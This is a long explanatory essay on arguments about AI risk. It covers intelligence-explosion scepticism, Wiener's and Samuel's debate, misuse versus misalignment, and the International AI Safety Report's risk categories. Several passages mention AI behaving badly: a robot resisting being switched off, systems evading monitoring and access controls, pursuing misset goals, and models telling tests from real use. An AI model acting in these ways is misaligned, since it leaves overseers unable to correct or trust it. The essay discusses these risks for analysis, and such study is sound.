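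In a 2017 essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that people who fear superintelligent AI are really describing capitalism. He used Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Technology companies already pursue growth this way, Chiang wrote, whatever the harm to other people, and their founders imagine a superintelligence that behaves as their companies do. *Beyond Automation*, published in the socialist magazine Monthly Review in 1964, made a similar argument about the automation scare, which it took as a sign that capitalism itself was breaking down. Chiang's explanation is convincing for entrepreneurs such as Musk, but less so for Turing and Good, who were academics and codebreakers. It also gives people a reason to take the fear seriously. If companies made up of people and subject to law can do great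 harm by pursuing a narrow goal, a more capable system with a narrow goal could presumably do so too.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, looked at about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for a 2019 article and found four recurring hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope that machines will let them live longer, but fear that they will stop being human; they want machines to do their work, but fear becoming obsolete; they want machines to satisfy their desires, but fear losing interest in one another; and they want machines to give them power, but fear that the machines will turn on them. On this view the fears come with the hopes, so people will keep telling such stories whatever real machines are like. This explains why the same endings kept returning in the decades before anyone had a computer, but it doesn't explain as well why the fear was stronger at some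 times than at others.

Carr suspects that the fear reflects a change in people's mood more than a change in the prospects for AI. In 1965 Good presented his machine as humanity's hope, and fifty years later people expected it to destroy them. Carr exaggerates the contrast, though, since Good had seen the danger too.

### What origins can show

None of these explanations settles whether the fear is justified. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A man may fear that his house will burn down because he saw a fire as a child, but his wiring may still be faulty, and he would need to have it inspected to find out.

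People who are not afraid can have interests too. Schaeffer reports that IBM's president correctly predicted that a demonstration of Samuel's program would raise the company's share price by fifteen points. The president, Thomas Watson Jr., later sat on the automation commission. Because IBM made computers, he dissociated himself from any recommendation involving them. His interest in reassuring the public does not show that the commission's economics was wrong.

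The fear's origins matter when people treat the number of believers as evidence that it is well founded. Turing and Forster both knew Butler's work, so their agreement with him counts for less than if each had reached the idea alone. If Cave and Dihal are right, people would fear intelligent machines even if the machines were harmless, so the fear's popularity is no evidence that it is well founded.

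People also assumed, without examining the idea, that ability is a single scale on which machines overtake people. The committee quoted the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, who made this assumption when he said that new machines had, on average, the skills of someone with a high school diploma. But a machine that bores engine blocks cannot read a letter or look after a child. Those who saw the Nealey game as a sign that computers would soon be smarter than people made the same assumption, and so do Price and Tallinn when they compare one curve with one line.

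Many of these writers also went from describing machines that replace workers to describing machines that replace humankind, without asking what would happen to the machines' owners. The 400 men who made engine blocks in 1954 lost their jobs to machines, but the car company that owned the machines still decided what to make.

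## The case that no runaway follows

Most sceptics about an intelligence explosion accept that machines will keep improving and that AI will help to improve them, but doubt that this help will lead to a runaway. Some expect the process to gradually stop. Others expect it to continue, but slowly, or across so many companies and countries that no single system gets far ahead.

### Ideas get harder to find

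Since the early 1970s the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. But Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

These economists treat growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

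Chip density grew steadily by about 35 per cent a year while the number of researchers kept rising, so each researcher must have contributed less and less. The decline averaged 6.8 per cent a year, compared with about 5 per cent for crop yields and for progress against cancer and heart disease. Research productivity has also fallen across the American economy as a whole. Research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, and a given amount of research now yields one forty-first of the growth it did then. If inventors were making up for declines in older technologies by moving on to new ones, as from steam to electricity to semiconductors, productivity would have held up across the economy.

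In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses these findings to argue against Good. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, in constant prices, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Stricter rules for drug trials probably explain some of that decline. Thorstad attributes falling productivity to the difficulty of the remaining problems rather than to the researchers. Artificial researchers might remember more and learn faster, but they would face the same problems, and even a small decline in productivity would compound over many rounds of self-improvement.

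But the workforce also compounds over those rounds. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers could multiply as chips improve, because a better chip or program lets their owner run more of them. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that each doubling of their quality doubles the research they do in a month, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, so progress speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find. If each doubling needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows and Thorstad's conclusion holds.

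The chip figures are awkward for him on this test. 80,000 Hours reads the same research as showing that investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold, or about twenty doublings. Each doubling therefore took only about 15 per cent more work than the last. That does not show that AI research would speed up, because chips have never done the research by themselves, and improvements to AI software may run out sooner than improvements to transistors did. But a sceptic has to show how fast the difficulty rises, not only that it rises.

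The baseline is also open to question. Bloom and colleagues count a steady percentage gain as constant output, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that this is an odd standard for chips that are already 32 million times as dense as those of the early 1970s. The next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did, so it is not surprising that it takes more people.

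Thorstad also warns against extending steep curves. A well-known 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth has slowed, and the United Nations expects a peak of around 11 billion. 80,000 Hours draws a different lesson from the same history. It argues that economic growth sped up over thousands of years and levelled off in the last century, when population stopped rising in step with output, and that workers an owner can manufacture would restore the link. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* likewise treats the slower growth of the past fifty years as an exception to a long acceleration, in which people got better at finding ideas faster than ideas got harder to find. The disagreement is about whether the supply of researchers will grow with what they produce. Bloom's data cannot settle that, because they come from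 a world where the supply did not grow in this way.

### A model of stagnation

François Chollet, who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, went further than Thorstad and argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that a self-improving AI would stagnate. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each makes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that her limited effort allows. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246.

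He then imagined an AI whose discoveries speed up its own work, but where each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Its total knowledge approaches a ceiling, so its working speed levels off. Since its discoveries keep shrinking in value, its rate of progress falls towards zero.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions favor it. Chollet admits that he chose random values because he had no data. His simulation doesn't obviously support the constant factor either. The second researcher contributed well under half as much as the first, but the third contributed about four-fifths as much as the second, so the decline was already much slower. Chollet also concedes that progress could be exponential for a while if enough big discoveries remain. People who fear an explosion need only that early phase to last long enough to take machines well past human ability.

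### Is progress only linear?

Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. He invites believers in a runaway to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially.

Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds. Thorstad's claim that nobody has offered a plausible exponential measure is now out of date. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's models could do tasks of a little under an hour in early 2025, and tasks of more than a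 working day by June 2026. Developers were using far more computing power by then, so this isn't evidence that the models improve themselves. A time horizon also isn't the same as general intelligence.

His larger argument still holds, because it is about the burden of proof. He defines the singularity hypothesis as growth that keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he reasonably says that such a claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond what people know now. Someone who fears that AI will compress ten years of progress into one is making a smaller claim, which much of his paper does not refute.

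### The slowest part sets the pace

Suppose improving an AI model takes 100 days. People spend 90 of those days writing code, planning experiments and interpreting results, and the other 10 waiting for a training run to finish. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up the work but not the wait.

| Speed of the 90 days' work | Length of the project | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 100 days | None |
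| 10 times faster | 19 days | About 5 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 days | About 9 times |
| Infinitely fast | 10 days | 10 times |

However clever the AI becomes, the project can never go more than ten times as fast. Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to the steps of an algorithm and credits the point to the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. He thinks AI research has many steps that are hard to speed up. Better hardware requires mines, power supplies and chip plants that cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Companies may greatly speed up some of this work, but he doubts they could make all of it thousands of times more efficient overnight.

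Chollet now relies mainly on the argument about bottlenecks. In an interview clip (*François Chollet*, AI Podcast Clips), he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but doesn't expect it to explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

Sceptics sometimes claim too much for bottlenecks. In his summary, Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion, but the arithmetic shows only a limit on speed. A tenfold gain would still turn a decade of research into a year. The limit also rises if the slow part shrinks. Researchers with unlimited time to think could choose smaller experiments, or get more out of each one. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose minds run a thousand times faster but who cannot do new physics or biology experiments. He guesses, without any measurement, that progress might go 50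 times faster instead of a thousand, which would still be an enormous acceleration despite a large bottleneck.

A January 2026 report by the Centre for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think-tank at Georgetown University, quoted in Hindustan Times, describes a scenario in which AI raises the productivity of AI research tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, and bottlenecks are "soon overcome". The table shows how much of the research work machines would have to take over. If the remaining human work goes no faster than before, a hundredfold gain requires machines to do 99 per cent of the work, and a thousandfold gain 99.9 per cent. The few tasks left to people would then limit the gain more than the speed of coding would.

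Computing power is the bottleneck that would be hardest to remove with clever software. Newer models still take more of it to train than their predecessors, so developers have to wait for data centres. Helen Toner, who leads CSET and was a lead author of its report, adds that companies have to divide their chips between customers, training and research. A popular product therefore leaves less capacity for the next one, at least in the short term.

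### Minds, tools and culture

All of this assumes that a machine's intelligence is a quantity that can increase. Chollet rejected that assumption in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he founded.

Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, computers and other people. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote. If brainpower alone decided what people achieve, he thought, the few people with extremely high IQs would have taken over the world. He argued that its surroundings would also limit a superhuman brain. Only a whole civilisation can build AI, in his view, so a single AI could not build a better one by itself, just as no single person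 could.

He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist and that every mind is specialised, including the human mind, which is specialised in being human.

The theorem is true but has little to do with the real world, because it averages over every possible pattern of events, including those in which the past can't be used to predict the future. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that has come up heads a thousand times. Among all possible sequences of tosses, tails is as likely as heads to come next, but anyone in the real world would bet on heads. A method that relies on patterns can be very general as long as there are patterns to find. Yudkowsky points out that human intelligence, unlike an octopus's, was general enough to work on the Moon.

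He also has a good answer to the point about IQ. The cleverest people have much the same brains as everyone else, so their achievements are little evidence of what a very different mind could do. Likewise, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that people would never reach the Moon. His other evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned from centuries of play.

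Go is a favourable case for him, though, because a program can play itself millions of times and learn at once who won each game. Nobody can find out that way whether a drug is safe, or whether a new training method still works on a model a hundred times larger. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture, but not that it could do without experiments.

Developments since 2017 have undercut one of Chollet's premises and supported another. He described existing AI as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go, which is no longer true of the leading models. According to Hindustan Times, a frontier system can take a rough idea for an efficiency gain, design an experiment, test it on a small model and propose a plan for a large one. But these models learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, much as Chollet's theory would suggest. This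 weakens his conclusion, because a program that starts with much of a civilisation's written knowledge is nothing like a child in a jungle, and its owner can copy the program along with that knowledge.

Chollet's argument therefore counts against a mind that becomes all-powerful by thinking alone. It is much weaker against a large population of AI systems with access to computers, laboratories and each other's results. He could reply that such a population is a civilisation, whose progress would be civilisation's progress. That may be so, but his argument does not show that this progress would keep to the human pace.

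### Progress by many hands

The economist Robin Hanson expects the economy to grow far faster than it does today, but he denies that one machine or project would run ahead of everyone else. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on their shared blog, he argued that progress mostly comes from many small innovations by many people and firms, who buy, copy and build on each other's work. A project that relied on its own inventions would be competing with everyone else's combined.

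In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding takes a similar view of tools, which he says "an enormous conglomerate" already builds and improves. He cites the software engineer Ramez Naam, who argues that machines designing machines would be a smaller change than it seems, because people already use each generation of technology to build the next.

Yudkowsky's counterexample is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky argues that combining many minds through speech and writing is inefficient, and that copies of one AI system might not have to communicate that way. But one person can keep track of a whole chess game. An AI model depends on chips, software and training data from thousands of suppliers, and no one person could make all of those.

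Kapoor and Narayanan, writing in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, say that the core AI techniques are well known and that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced systems within months, as Hanson would predict. But a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If research went ten times as fast as it does now, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. 80,000 Hours thinks a single company could end up with 10 or 100 times the intellectual firepower of the whole scientific community. Hanson's argument makes that less likely, but it depends on ideas continuing to leak, and they might leak less if the researchers were programs that never changed jobs.

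If Hanson is right, people have less to fear from a single machine taking control, but they could still lose their influence to many machines, as Butler's Erewhonian expected.

### Slow spread through society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think both sides pay too much attention to the machines. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity or the internet and separates methods, applications and adoption. A language model is a method, and a code editor that uses it is an application. Adoption comes later, first as individuals learn to use the product and then as organisations and laws change around it. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do.

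One of their examples is American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. A more recent example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which are more capable than its standard ones. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan citing figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which show that before GPT-5, fewer than 1 per cent of free users and 7 per cent of paying users were using these models on a given day, although they had been available for nearly a year.

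The two authors have since restated their position in a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They deny that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI's power are outside the system and better technical design cannot remove them. A model that redesigned itself overnight would still need customers, permits and access to other people's equipment. They also count the tools people use, including AI, as part of human ability, so better AI raises the standard that machines have to beat. They think computers can far surpass people at chess, where sheer calculation is an advantage, but they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, and the framework would look weaker if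 they failed.

Slow adoption is a strong argument against sudden mass unemployment but a weaker one against an explosion in research, since an AI company can use a new model in its own work without waiting for others to adopt it. Hindustan Times reports that Claude's share of the code Anthropic publishes rose from a low single-digit percentage to more than 80% in just over a year. The guide's claim that the field is "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement has become harder to defend. Large models can now build small ones unaided, though no model can yet build its own successor.

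Kapoor and Narayanan have acknowledged some of this progress themselves. In May 2026 they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. They found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing work. They still accepted that the experiment adds to "mounting evidence" that agents can work with little or no help for very long periods on certain tasks.

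Their argument about safety is separate from their argument about adoption. They believe that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A company can, for example, monitor a system and deny it access to anything its task does not require. These controls would keep a misaligned system from doing much damage, but only if the system doesn't find a way round them and every company that runs one applies them, even when it is in a hurry.

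Their ranking of risks follows from treating AI as a tool that people deploy. *Here's why we need to start thinking of AI as "normal"* reports that they recommend worrying more about how AI could worsen existing social problems than about new ones it might create. They also take misuse seriously, and would rather strengthen society's defences than try to keep the technology out of dangerous hands. In their May 2026 essay on government intervention, they say that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. An attacker can use a new model at once, even though a hospital may need years to change how it works before it can benefit.

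## The case that people are the main danger

Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about misuse is older than the term "artificial intelligence". The mathematician Norbert Wiener had it in the 1940s. During the Second World War he worked on the mathematics of aiming anti-aircraft guns. According to The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*, the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki confirmed his belief that the technology of communication and control he had helped to create was dangerous. He refused to do any more military work. He called the science of communication and control cybernetics, and in his 1948 book of that name he wrote that he had only "a very slight hope" that its benefits would outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power.

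### A machine for governing

In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed *Cybernetics* in Le Monde and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. It would collect figures on production, markets and public opinion, predict how people would probably react, and work out the State's best move. The State would become the best-informed player in every game and could offer its opponents a choice between ruin and cooperation. Dubarle knew that such predictions are unstable, because people change the rules as they play. He thought they could become stable only if the public was too ignorant to resist a skilled player or was willing to leave its decisions to a privileged few.

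Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, replied that this machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He wrote that the real danger was that one person or "a block of human beings" might use such machines to tighten their hold on everyone else. He added that political leaders might not even need the machines if they governed by techniques that were just as mechanical. The quotation is from the revised edition of 1954, but *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes the same phrase from the 1950 edition.

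Wiener's reason for blaming people applied to the machines of his day. He wrote that the machine "cannot yet" take account of the enormous range of things people might do, and that this weakness "saves us so far" from being dominated by machines.

Wiener also thought that something like Dubarle's machine was already running, without a computer, on both sides of the Cold War. It consisted of officials who applied game theory to military and political conflict. He counted armies, corporations and government bureaus as machines "of flesh and blood" if they used people as cogs. His version of the view therefore includes organisations as well as individual villains, because an organisation can do harm that none of its members would have chosen. He thought this was as much a human danger as a dictator was.

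A few pages later, Wiener described a danger that doesn't depend on anyone's bad intentions. A decision-making machine that can't learn is completely literal-minded. He compared it to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. If the machine can learn, it still doesn't have to make decisions that people would accept. Wiener's example was a learning chess machine whose builders have not fixed the rules of chess. It might turn, without warning, into a machine that does something completely different.

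Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the same idea from *The Machine Age*, a 1949 essay in which Wiener predicted that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to have asked. So Wiener held both worries before the 1950 book came out. He saw no conflict between them because he traced both to people. Some want power, and others have plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", his term for knowing what one's purposes should be. He knew of an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano but cared only about the mechanism, not the music.

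### The exchange of 1960

By 1960 Wiener was giving more weight to the danger from the machine itself. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, he attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always intervene. His best evidence was Arthur Samuel's checkers program.

Wiener first argued that a machine can act faster than people can understand what it is doing. People might eventually be able to explain everything it did, but by then the damage could be done. Turing had suggested turning off the power at strategic moments. By Wiener's argument, this does not solve the problem, because people might not know which moments those were until afterwards. He compared the operators to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he no longer senses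 his body's position.

Wiener also argued that a machine may pursue a goal its owners don't really want. Suppose the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. It may fill his warehouses with bottles nobody wants and bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would one day help to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring in those games did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people who use a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

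Samuel answered in Science that September, "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that someone did not put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from those by following the programmer's rules.

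Samuel's argument is a good answer to the claim that machines have a will, but the bottle factory is dangerous without one, because it does what its owner asked and makes as many bottles as possible. Samuel's subsidiary intentions are also a source of danger, because a programmer can approve of the goal and every rule and still be appalled by what follows from them. If Samuel had reversed that one sign in his checkers program, the program would have learned to lose, even though the mistake was his.

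Samuel had a stronger case against another part of the article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who, he thought, must often have ended up controlling their Roman masters. He concluded that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But slavery frustrates a slave's own wishes, and the comparison does not apply to machines unless they have wishes too. Wiener also used the genie from the *Arabian Nights*, who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him. A reader who remembered only the slave and the genie could fairly think Wiener was predicting a revolt.

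Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about responsibility than they seemed to. Wiener had written in his book that anyone who throws his responsibility onto a machine will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind". They disagreed about whether the people responsible for a machine also control it. The owner of a dam, for example, is responsible for a flood that he can't stop. Samuel's position has since become harder to defend, because he assumed that a programmer specifies the machine's rules in advance, whereas a training program sets the weights of a current model. The model's makers are still responsible for it, but they know much less about what they have put into it than Samuel knew about his programs.

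Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". When a scholar asked him to review one of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "almost paranoid" and complained of people who were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred the paper under review, from the early 1950s, in which Wiener described the danger of machines as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

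Wiener's reason in that paper was that machines were much less complex than the human organism. Samuel admitted that the gap had narrowed, and expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. He nevertheless called the conclusion "still valid", because he thought no machine, however complex, would ever have purposes of its own. Samuel's version of the view, unlike Wiener's, doesn't depend on machines staying crude, but it doesn't account for the bottle factory.

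Robert Fano, a computer scientist at MIT, gave a popular version of Samuel's argument in an article printed just before *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener. He said a computer might be dangerous in irresponsible hands, but so is a knife, and nobody would ban knives. A knife makes no choices, so the comparison works for a computer that adds up a payroll but less well for a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal.

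### Small groups and evil robots

Wiener had mostly feared governments and large organisations. Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended that fear to individuals and small groups in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an article published in Wired in April 2000. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, so only states had built them. Joy argued that weapons based on genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would mainly require knowledge. They could also copy themselves, so a small release might do enormous damage.

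The danger grows as more people become able to make such a weapon, even if people become no more malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would use it. If a thousand people are able to make one, the chance that any would use it is about one in ten thousand. If a hundred million people are able to, about ten would. The real increase could be larger, because someone who spends ten years training as a biologist may be less likely than average to want a massacre, and a machine that supplies the expertise removes that filter.

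Joy belongs only partly to this camp. He had read Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he also feared that robots would replace people. To address both dangers, he proposed giving up some kinds of research altogether.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, dismissed the fear of evil machines in 2015 by comparing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought that talk of killer robots distracted people from what automation would do to jobs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Ng's comparison assumes that the problem is remote and that people will have time to deal with it when it arrives, but it doesn't show how remote the problem is.

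In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. Like Pinker, they argued that a machine could be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone, and they thought weapons and economic disruption were more realistic dangers. Bostrom starts from much the same premise, that intelligence doesn't determine a machine's goals, but he reaches the opposite conclusion because becoming more intelligent wouldn't make a machine good.

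LeCun then argued about the article with Russell on Facebook. Russell cited the coffee robot that resists being switched off. LeCun answered that designers would build in safeguards and correct the machine's objective when it behaved unexpectedly. By this point they were arguing about whether engineers would notice a badly chosen objective in time, the question Wiener raised in 1960, rather than about hostility.

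The view still has many supporters. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, treats predictions of a machine takeover as another kind of hype and blames AI's harms on the companies that sell it and the employers who use it against workers. *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, warns about the power AI gives to a few companies and says that only people can bear full moral responsibility for what AI does.

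*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes a position between the camps. It argues that people give AI systems control of decisions about war, rather than the systems seizing it. Governments do this in response to threats that may be exaggerated, sometimes by the firms selling the systems. The paper calls this "handing over the keys to the city" and warns that it could solve a bad problem by creating an even worse one. If that is right, people cause the disaster by losing control to machines, so there is no clear answer to whether people or machines are the main danger.

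### The argument in premises

Supporters of the view usually give their reasons separately. Put together, the best version runs like this:

1. Every AI system in use acts for some person or organisation.
2. People have motives for harming one another and a long record of doing it.
3. They can misuse the systems that already exist, so the danger does not depend on any speculative ability.
4. Time and money spent on hostile machines are not available for nearer harms.
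5. Therefore anyone who wants to prevent harm from AI should concentrate on what people do with it.

The first premise is true of nearly every product on sale, but acting for someone doesn't rule out harming him. An accountant acts for his client and can still ruin him through a misunderstanding, and the bottle factory was acting for its owner when it bankrupted him.

Nobody can reasonably deny the second premise, and it is the main reason the argument is persuasive. Anyone estimating the chance of a war or a massacre has centuries of evidence, but there is no comparable record for highly capable machines that pursue the wrong goal. Still, the lack of a record is weak evidence that a new technology is safe, just as the fact that no atomic bomb had destroyed a city by 1944 was weak evidence that none would.

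The third premise is true of fraud, fake images and many cyberattacks. It is less clearly true of catastrophes. A cult that wants to kill millions with an engineered virus may need a better model than any that exists, as well as a laboratory and people who can work in it. Sceptics sometimes compare a recent fraud with a takeover that might happen in twenty years, which makes the fraud seem more real. A fair comparison would set present misuse beside present malfunctions, and possible future catastrophes caused by people beside those caused by AI.

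The fourth premise is empirical, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of it. In their survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2025, reading about the existential risks of AI made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the claim about public attention, though it does not show how researchers and legislators divide their limited time.

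Some of the work protects against both misuse and misalignment. A company that protects its model from thieves makes it harder for people to misuse the model and for a misaligned system to get a copy of itself out. But the two goals can conflict, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue, because a more obedient system is more useful to a criminal.

The conclusion is therefore most convincing as advice about priorities. Someone can accept all four premises, put most of their effort into preventing misuse, and still think that an AI with a badly set goal could kill a great many people.

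### How the International AI Safety Report divides the risks

The experts who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, sort risks by their source:

- Malicious use includes scams and fake intimate images, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and the loss of human control.
- Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society. They include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions, and they can arise when every system works and nobody means any harm.

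The evidence on malicious use of AI is strongest for the less catastrophic harms. The experts consider criminal use of AI-generated content well documented, though they have little systematic data on how common or severe it is. They report that criminals and groups linked to states use AI in cyberattacks, but they can't tell whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Experiments show AI can change people's opinions about as well as human writers, but documented cases of manipulation outside the laboratory are not yet widespread.

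The evidence on biological weapons is indirect. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. Experts find it hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still hinders people who try.

Malfunctions show a similar pattern. Made-up facts, faulty code and misleading advice are common. The experts judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities that loss of control would require, but were getting better at some of them, such as working without supervision. They also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. The experts considered evidence up to the start of 2026, and systems have improved since.

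On the systemic risks of AI, researchers found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for younger workers in jobs that AI can do. Early studies also suggested that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking.

These findings support the view that people are the main danger when judged by harm so far, but much less when judged by possible catastrophes. Neither an engineered pandemic nor a loss of control had happened, so the experts had to reason about both from AI's partial abilities. The systemic risks fit neither side well. An employer who replaces junior staff with software does so deliberately, but he is not misusing the software, and it is not out of control.

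### Whom the argument refutes

Most of the people who seriously argued for the older fear did not base it on machines hating people, so it is no answer to them that machines have no reason to. That observation does count against many films and against Čapek's robots, at least before a scientist gives them irritability. But as Taylor and Dorin note, Butler thought machines would probably take good care of people, at least while the machines still needed them. Good, Omohundro and Bostrom worried about control, resources and badly chosen goals. To answer them, a critic has to show that people will give machines the right goals, or will notice the wrong ones in time to correct them. LeCun at least tried to do this when Russell pressed him.

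The critics aren't entirely to blame for choosing an easier target. Butler wrote of an inferior race, and Wiener compared machines to slaves and genies. Journalists and film-makers have used such images much more, so a scientist asked about killer robots in an interview may well be answering the question the public has in mind.

The view that people are the main danger also developed alongside the fear of machines. Butler published his theory that machines are extra limbs only two years after his letter predicting their rule. Wiener was writing about the concentration of power in 1947, four years before Turing's talk about machines taking control and twelve before Good's first account of an intelligence explosion. Wiener's emphasis then shifted towards the danger from machines, after a program had learned to beat its author. The order of events can't show which view is right, but it contradicts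 the suggestion that experts used to fear machines and have since learned better.

The two dangers still need different remedies. If a dictator had Dubarle's machine, making it understand his wishes better would make things worse, and his subjects would need courts, rivals or an army that refused his orders. None of those would have helped the owner of the bottle factory, who needed a machine that checked whether he wanted so many bottles.

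## Does the improvement loop sustain itself?

Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's bottle factory would both be more dangerous if AI could make itself far more capable within a year or two. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, but that alone doesn't produce a runaway, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. In a runaway, each improvement would bring the next one sooner even if nobody added staff or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration and examines whether it has begun.

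### The growth model

They start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research produces growth:

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when training a model of a given ability takes less computing power. If a new method takes a third as much, A triples. A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, judged by the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2.

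L is research effort, and λ (lambda) is how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. β (beta) is how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A takes a team of fixed size 1.41 times as long as the previous one.

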